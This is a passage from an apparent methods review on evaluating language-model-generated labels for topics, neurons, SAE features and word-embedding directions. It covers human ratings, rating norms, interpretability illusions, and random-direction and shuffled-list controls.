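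One-word labels from the GPT models scored slightly below 3, while their longer labels scored well. Flan scored poorly with both prompts. For a topic with keywords including "carbon", "forests" and "photosynthesis", GPT-4o's one-word label was "carbon", which could describe many topics. Its longer label, "carbon cycle in forests", was one word over the three-word limit but much more informative. GPT-4o mini invented the word "carbonology" to fit the one-word limit. Sato and colleagues might have got better labels, and perhaps fewer refusals, if they had allowed more words.

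The scores depend on how specific the judges want a label to be. Another topic had "earthworms" and "earthworm" as its first two keywords. Kozlowski, Pradier and Benz gave the label "earthworm" a 3 and "soil ecosystems" a 5, although "soil ecosystems" leaves out the animal that distinguishes this topic from others about soil. They suggest that non-experts would probably write worse labels than the GPT models, but they didn't test this.

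People can rate a model's labels very highly when they see no alternatives. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), a model named clusters of social media posts, and people rated the names 4.58 out of 5 on average for appropriateness. They saw each name alongside up to ten posts from the cluster and the model's summary of it. The summary may have persuaded some of them that the name fit, and they had no wrong names to compare it with.

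Other studies measure how close the models' labels are to human ones. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025) compared models' labels for topics in Italian Supreme Court judgments with those of a legal expert, and found that they were close in meaning and that the models differed little. Because the study used only one expert, we can't tell whether a second expert's labels would have been any closer to the first's. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) cites earlier work by the same researchers in which models' names for clusters were very similar to those of human reviewers and also more consistent. As with agreement among several models, however, consistency can mean that the same mistake is being repeated.

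Automatic measures cannot replace human judges here. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) compared human descriptions of clusters of scientific papers with those from six model-based methods. The human descriptions ranked around the middle for how well they covered the papers' content, and never came first on the adjusted Rand index. This could mean that the models wrote better descriptions or that the measures don't capture what people value in a description, and only human readers could determine which.

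### Asking people to use the label

A label should help someone who hasn't seen the evidence behind it. Murray and colleagues tested this by showing annotators the most prominent papers and journals of a cluster together with four labels, the correct one and three from random clusters in the same field. They ran the test on 50 clusters in each of four fields, once with labels written by GPT-4 and once with lists of twelve keywords.

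| Field | GPT-4 labels | Keyword lists |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 78% | 70% |
| Oncology | 82% | 90% |
| Artificial intelligence | 90% | 92% |
| Psychology | 82% | 94% |

Across the four fields, annotators chose correctly for 166 of 200 clusters when given GPT-4's labels and for 173 when given the keywords. Guessing would give about 50. The labels were nearly as good as the much longer keyword lists. The keywords also had an unfair advantage, because annotators could match a rare word such as "abscisic" in the list to the paper titles without understanding the topic.

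The researchers did the annotation themselves. Two of them labelled the same 50 plant-biology clusters and chose the same label for only 38, so some of the errors may come from the difficulty of the subject. The test would have been harder if the wrong labels had come from similar clusters.

In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used model-written descriptions of SAE features to predict whether a feature would be active on a passage. The features came from a model that searches medical texts. The experts answered on a four-point scale, and their average answers had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual activations. They were right on 27 of 30 passages. In all three mistakes, they judged a feature inactive when it was active.

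The researchers picked the 30 features at random from the 60 that scored best in automatic tests, so the result shows how useful good descriptions can be. Typical descriptions would probably do worse. The result is also compatible with many false alarms on ordinary text, where most passages are inactive. The experts raised no false alarms on 15 inactive passages, but this would happen about one time in 28 even if the false-alarm rate were 20 per cent.

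The multiple-choice test would be easy to adapt to a word embedding. A person could see ten high-scoring words that the labeller hadn't seen, then choose between the direction's own label and the labels of the three most similar directions. People would often choose "operating systems" over "technology", because "technology" would also fit the neighbouring directions. Each answer would be right or wrong, with a 25 per cent chance of guessing correctly, so the results wouldn't depend on how generous the judges felt.

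### Checking labels against rating norms

Researchers can check a label without asking anyone to judge it by using rating norms, which are psychologists' collections of human word ratings. If a direction is labelled "danger", words for things that people rate as more dangerous should score higher on it.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline compared directions in the input tables of language models with ratings from 1,750 people in the United States, with an average of 24 ratings for each word on each scale. But they built every direction from a named pair of opposites, so they didn't test whether a labeller can find the right name.

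One could use the same ratings for that purpose by labelling the directions first, then correlating each direction with every available scale and checking whether the scale named in the label correlates most strongly. This is safer than checking only the matching scale, because the scales overlap. People tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big, so a direction that concerns softness would probably correlate with ratings of kindness too.

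ICA components may correlate less well with human ratings even when their labels are right. When Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 per cent. They attribute the fall to whitening removing overlaps between directions that are also present in human judgements. ICA starts by whitening the embeddings, so its components could lose some of the correlation too.

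A poor match can also be the fault of the direction. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, found that directions built from opposites don't always work well. In a GloVe embedding, a direction for size overestimated bees and ants, and one for wealth overestimated tights and stockings. They therefore used the human ratings to find a better direction $d$, by minimising

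$$J = \sum_{w} \left(v_w \cdot d - c\,y_w - b\right)^2$$

where $y_w$ is the average rating of word $w$, and $c$ and $b$ adjust for the different scales of the ratings and the scores. The best versions combined the ratings with the original opposites, and they helped most where the opposites alone had worked badly.

Another way to check the label "danger", then, would be to fit a direction to human ratings of danger and see how close it is to the component with that label. The fit needs many rated words, though. Most of the categories that Erk and Apidianaki used for properties such as size had about 50 words, and each vector has 300 numbers, so some direction would fit almost any set of ratings perfectly. They therefore tested each direction on words left out of the fit. They counted how many pairs of words the direction put in the same order as people did, including pairs of a left-out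 word and one used in the fit.

Comparing words within one category makes the check stricter. A direction labelled "size" might score animals above clothes only because it is related to animals. To pass the check among animals, it must score elephants above dogs and dogs above ants.

Models can supply ratings for words that people haven't rated, although Chlapanis and colleagues found them weaker on some scales than on others. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did well at the simpler job of sorting properties into fixed categories, using properties that people and models had listed. When human coders did the sorting instead, the average correlation between models and people changed by only 0.014. But if the model that wrote a label, or one trained on similar text, also supplies the ratings, the label and the ratings could share a mistake, so a sample of human ratings is still necessary.

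Rating norms suit labels for qualities that come in degrees, such as danger or size. Many ICA components have labels like "operating systems" or "cell biology", for which no such scale exists. To check those labels, people would have to judge whether individual words belong to the category, preferably without seeing the words' scores on the component.

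## How a plausible label turns out to be wrong

A label can fit the top words and sound right but still misdescribe the direction. This happens for several reasons, and a check that catches one kind of mistake often misses another. Researchers have documented most of these mistakes in labels for neurons and SAE features, but nearly all of them have a counterpart in static word embeddings.

### One direction, several convincing labels

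Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, which gave each sentence a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences that scored highest on it. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked what songs meant, the top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events, and the top sentences from novels showed characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

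Someone with only one of these collections would have had a convincing label and no reason to doubt it. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

The researchers made similar lists from random directions and from random sentences. Two annotators judged each list without knowing whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
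|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns on random directions were also just as strong, covering about seven of the ten sentences. With so few lists, the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by about 20 percentage points. Even so, finding a pattern was not evidence that a neuron was special.

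The labels changed between collections partly because BERT places each collection in its own region of the space, so following the same direction leads to a different group of sentences at the edge of each region. The annotators may also have seen some patterns that weren't there, since one found 23 patterns in 40 lists and another found 40 patterns in 25 lists.

Even drawing new examples from the same corpus can change a label. Van der Ben and colleagues did this several times for one SAE feature. One draw led to the label "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction", and another to "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums".

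People often drop names or rare words from a static embedding's fixed vocabulary before making the lists, which also changes the examples. One can check whether this affects the labels by labelling each direction twice, once from the 20,000 most common words and once from the rest. If the two labels are unrelated, neither describes the whole direction.

### Why a random direction can have related top words

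Similar words have similar vectors, so they tend to score alike on any direction. If $d$ is a random direction, the correlation between the scores of words $w$ and $u$, over all possible choices of $d$, is simply their cosine similarity:

$$\text{corr}(v_w \cdot d,\; v_u \cdot d) = \frac{v_w \cdot v_u}{\lVert v_w\rVert\,\lVert v_u\rVert}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has 30,000 words, all with vectors of length one, and "violin" is the top word on a random direction. If the words' scores on that direction follow a bell curve, "violin" scores about 4 standard deviations above the average. If "cello" has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with "violin", its expected score is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 standard deviations above the average. "Cello" has about a one-in-three chance of being among the top 30 words, compared with one in a thousand for an unrelated word.

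The top words of a random direction tend to include small groups of neighbours. These groups are evidence that the embedding places similar words together, which is true whatever the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found signs of the same effect in BERT. When annotators had seen a pattern in the top sentences, those sentences were more often about as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours in the full space.

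Long vectors can add to the problem, because a word's score is its cosine with the direction multiplied by its length. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1 per cent of questions farthest from the others filled 48 per cent of the places in the lists. Removing these questions didn't make the patterns disappear, so the questions were only part of the cause. In a word embedding, a researcher can easily count how many lists each word appears on and, if a few words dominate, scale all the vectors to length one.

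The illusion is probably weaker in static embeddings than in BERT. The raw coordinates of static embeddings have an arbitrary orientation, so they are close to a random sample of directions. In the intrusion test by Musil and Mareček, GPT-3.5 did much worse on these coordinates than on ICA components. A list with "violin", "cello" and words from several other groups would often fail that test, but a person looking for any pattern might still find one.

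### The label fits the top words but not the others

Even explanations with high scores can fail on new examples. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, drawn at random from about 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the explanation.

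The neurons responded to only 64 per cent of the words and phrases that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only half of the text that activated the neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded in a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday. The test was strict, since any activation above zero counted as a response.

Huang and colleagues explain how such labels can get high simulation scores. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score is based on five top excerpts and five random ones, so the mistake can show only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.05 per cent. Across the 300 explanations, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, which combines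 precision and recall. The simulation scores were all high, which left little room for a correlation, but they didn't help to identify the best labels.

Testing the label on held-out words would catch such mistakes. For "days of the week", one would look up the scores of all seven.

To check the middle of the ranking as well, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and tested whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. About 1.6 per cent of pairs changed in the same direction in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. The items that did this on the most neurons were quotation marks, "can", "is", "are" and "was". So the neurons did have some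 consistent meaning, but much of it seems to concern grammar and style rather than the topics that the top sentences suggested, such as songs and history.

### A good description of something the model doesn't use

A label can predict when a neuron is active but still poorly describe what the neuron does, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. Huang and colleagues tested for this by replacing a neuron's activation with the one it had on a different input. For example, if neurons labelled "years" do represent the year, a model completing "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2001 when those neurons are given the values they had for 2000.

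The researchers ran tests of this kind on numbers, verbs, times and places. Changing neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations usually affected the answers no more than changing neurons chosen at random, though neurons labelled as numerical did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations matched the relevant words worked far better than either method, so useful neurons existed, but the explanations were mostly a poor guide to them. Even the useful neurons had to be changed hundreds at a time, and the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron was enough.

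A change in output isn't sufficient evidence for a label either. *CogBias* (2026) describes directions that a program had learned to associate with cognitive biases in language models. Adding these directions to the models' activations reduced the biases, but 100 random directions reduced them about as much, with no statistically significant difference in any of eight comparisons. In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025), by contrast, a direction linked to word frequency had a clear effect and a random direction had almost none. Any such test therefore needs to include random directions, and so does a test that moves word vectors along a labelled direction to see how a classifier's answers change.

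### Themes that don't require a trained model

An automated score can be high even when the model under study has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions that had random parameters, though some of these kept the trained input vectors. A further control gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that no token had a consistent representation.

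For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features and tried to recognise the tokens that activated them. Scores were similar for trained and random models and much lower for the control. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find features that respond to a single token, which are easy to label and predict.

The trained models differed from the random ones in a way that the average score did not show. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In random models, features that responded to many tokens usually had poor labels. In the largest trained model, some of these features had good labels, which suggests that they represented something more abstract than a word.

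The paper's first version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that many SAE features reflect the text and the network's design rather than what the model has learned. The revised version makes a more cautious claim that fits the evidence better. It argues that high average scores don't prove that features are meaningful, and that SAEs may still find meaningful ones in trained models.

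In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, then used the labels to distinguish passages that activated a feature from passages that didn't. Its average accuracy was 0.88 for the restricted SAE and 0.90 for an ordinary one of the same type.

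This restriction still leaves a lot of room for learning. In the 2,304-dimensional space used here, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular theme, so a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with the theme, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A stricter version used fixed random weights to determine when each feature is active. Only about 30 per cent of those features scored above 0.7, so learning did help. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

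An untrained static embedding has no themes, because each word starts with an unrelated random vector. The equivalent problem arises after training, when a program chooses which directions to label. ICA's labels may be good because ICA found special directions, or because many other directions in the embedding would also get good labels. The only way to tell which is to apply the same labeling procedure to random directions in that embedding.

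### A topic where there isn't one

Some directions mix several themes, and the top words may show only one of them. Suppose a direction is an equal mixture of two components, one about food and one about law. The strongest food words score 12 on their component and the strongest law words score 7 on theirs, with scores near zero on the other component. On the mixture, they score about 8.5 and 5. The top words are then all about food, so "food" seems to fit perfectly, even though law words such as "plaintiff" and "verdict" appear further down the list. Reading words at several score levels above the noise, not only the top 20, would reveal the second theme.

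Even when the list is visibly mixed, the label may obscure this. Heap and colleagues print one such label, for a feature of a trained model. It describes "security" as referring to protection and adds that "oz" is probably short for ounces, as though the two belonged together. Words such as "while" and "also" in a label are a good reason to check the list again.

Other directions track properties such as word frequency, length, part of speech or spelling, which all affect where words appear in texts. A labeller biased towards topics may give such a direction a topic label anyway. Andric gives an example from ICA on brain recordings of people listening to stories, rather than from a word embedding. One axis had a correlation of 0.51 with word frequency and 0.11 with how pleasant words are. A labeller shown a few pleasant words could easily have called it "pleasantness". Andric treats the link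 with pleasantness as secondary and notes that frequency was part of the data used to build the axes.

Another axis seemed to separate living from non-living things. After Andric removed the effects of word frequency, length and predictability, the two groups still differed by about half a standard deviation. On the frequency axis, the same adjustment left a difference of only 0.13, which was not statistically significant.

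The same check works on any embedding. Before labelling, one can calculate each direction's correlation with log frequency and word length, and compare the parts of speech and word endings among its top words with those in the whole vocabulary. If 14 of 20 top words end in "-ing" and only 5 per cent of the vocabulary does, a label should account for the ending before any shared topic. Words that fit a topic label should also score higher on the direction than other words of the same frequency and part of speech.

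A short program is safer than a language model for checking spelling. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 produce words to fit the explanations, over 95 per cent of the sentences were valid, but most of the mistakes concerned spelling and similar properties. Language models process tokens rather than individual letters.

### The wrong size or the wrong pole

Broad labels are hard to prove wrong. In one of the random Pythia models, the strongest examples of a feature all contained the token "lat", as in "latimes" and "Dovlatov". Llama's label for it began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". Another feature responded to "small" and got a label about adjectives of size. That label is close, but it wrongly predicts that the feature responds to "huge".

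A label's wording can also leave its scope unclear. Huang and colleagues found "related to" in more than 30 per cent of GPT-4's explanations. "Pizza and related food items" could mean pizza toppings or all Italian food. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark should count. A label like this can't be tested until someone decides what it covers, so the prompt should rule out "related to" and "specifically".

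One can test whether a label is too broad by trying it on the most similar directions. If "food" predicts the high-scoring words on the directions for baking, meat and restaurants equally well, it is too broad for any of them. If a label is too narrow, some high-scoring words won't fit it. Some measures don't detect this, including F1 in some settings. When Oikarinen and colleagues made the concepts for the final layer of an image-recognition network too narrow, F1 fell noticeably for only 57 per cent of them, whereas correlation fell for 99 per cent.

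A single label for both poles of a dimension can also imply a scale that doesn't exist. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes directions inside a language model and names each end separately. One direction runs from concrete to abstract, which is a plausible scale. Another has emotions at one end and careers at the other, so a single label for both would need an invented scale, perhaps from feeling to professionalism.

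The researchers based each label on three kinds of evidence: the words that the direction makes more or less probable, the concepts with the most extreme scores, and the text the model writes when they add the direction to its activations. In a static embedding, the simplest test is to compare the words at each pole with words that have average scores. If the lowest-scoring words are no less related to work than the average ones, the label "work" applies only to the positive pole.

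### Themes that belong to the corpus

Musil and Mareček found a component for surnames of famous people called David. Its label is correct, but nobody would expect the component to be a basic part of English word meaning. They trained the embedding on a corpus made up mostly of news and parliamentary proceedings, where Beckham and Letterman appear often. They see the component as evidence of how the corpus is organised, and suggest using ICA to study collections of texts. A theme peculiar to the corpus is useful for that purpose, but it is a mistake to present it as a fact about the language.

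Names, dates, places and technical terms among the top words are typical signs of a corpus theme, but some corpus themes are less obvious. In a news corpus, "fire", "rescue" and "victims" might form a component because reporters use them together. A labeller would probably call it "emergencies" without knowing that it reflects a style of reporting. Feldhus and Kopf similarly point out that a language model's concepts depend on the text it learned from.

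### Four controls for a word embedding

Each control in the table tests a different explanation for a plausible label.

| Control | How to set it up | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Replace ICA's rotation of the whitened table with a random one, then label the axes in the same way | Any direction would have given equally good labels |
| Shuffled word lists | Make each list from one top word of each of 20 different directions | The labeller finds themes in unrelated words |
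| Second corpus | Train an embedding on a different kind of text and look for a matching direction | The theme depends on one collection |
| Middle-ranked words | Test the label on words at several levels below the top | The label fits only a small group at the end |

The random rotation is a fairer comparison for ICA than the raw coordinates, because it uses the same whitening and differs only in the choice of directions. Suppose labels for 180 of 300 ICA components pass a test on held-out words. If labels for only 30 of 300 random axes pass, the ICA directions are clearly better. If 170 pass, the ICA labels may describe the top words correctly, but they give no reason to prefer the ICA directions. One should also compare the best ICA labels with the best labels for random axes, because a few out of 300 will look impressive by luck.

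Shuffled lists test only the labeller, not the directions. It is better to build them from the top words of other directions than from the whole vocabulary, because this keeps the same mixture of names, rare words and technical terms. If the labeller gives labels to 14 per cent of the shuffled lists, roughly the rate at which both of Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random sentences, it will probably also label some directions whose top words are unrelated. A labeller that declines to label any shuffled list can still label a random direction, because that direction's top words may really be related.

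Shuffling the labels is still needed to test the scorer. Chen examined four public scoring programs and found that three contained clues a simple rule could exploit.

For the second corpus, one can correlate each component's scores with those of every component in the other embedding, using the words that both embeddings contain. Even if two 300-component embeddings contained the same information, a random direction in one would have a correlation of only about 0.17 with its best match in the other. A match of 0.5 is therefore good evidence that the theme isn't confined to one corpus. A different kind of corpus is a better test, because a second collection of news might have the same component for people called David. A missing match is harder to interpret, since a collection of novels may not mention Letterman often enough to give the word a reliable vector.

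How to interpret middle-ranked words depends on the direction. The table gives invented figures for the share of words that fit a label at each level.

| Rank in a vocabulary of 30,000 | "Violins" | "Music" | "Concrete things" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 21–300 | 2% | 80% | 95% |
| 301–3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 80% |
| Around 15,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

"Violins" describes little beyond a small group of words. If the next 280 words are mostly about other instruments, the label is too narrow. If they are unrelated, the direction may be no better than a random one. "Music" has the pattern expected of a good ICA component, so the label shouldn't be rejected because it fits few words in the middle of the ranking. "Concrete things" describes a scale that runs through the whole vocabulary.

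Nobody seems to have published all four controls for a language model's labels on a static embedding. Results from older labellers may not hold for new ones, so each new labeller needs its own controls. A stronger model will probably leave more of the shuffled lists unlabelled, but it may also find subtler links between the neighbours at the end of a random direction and give that direction a better label.
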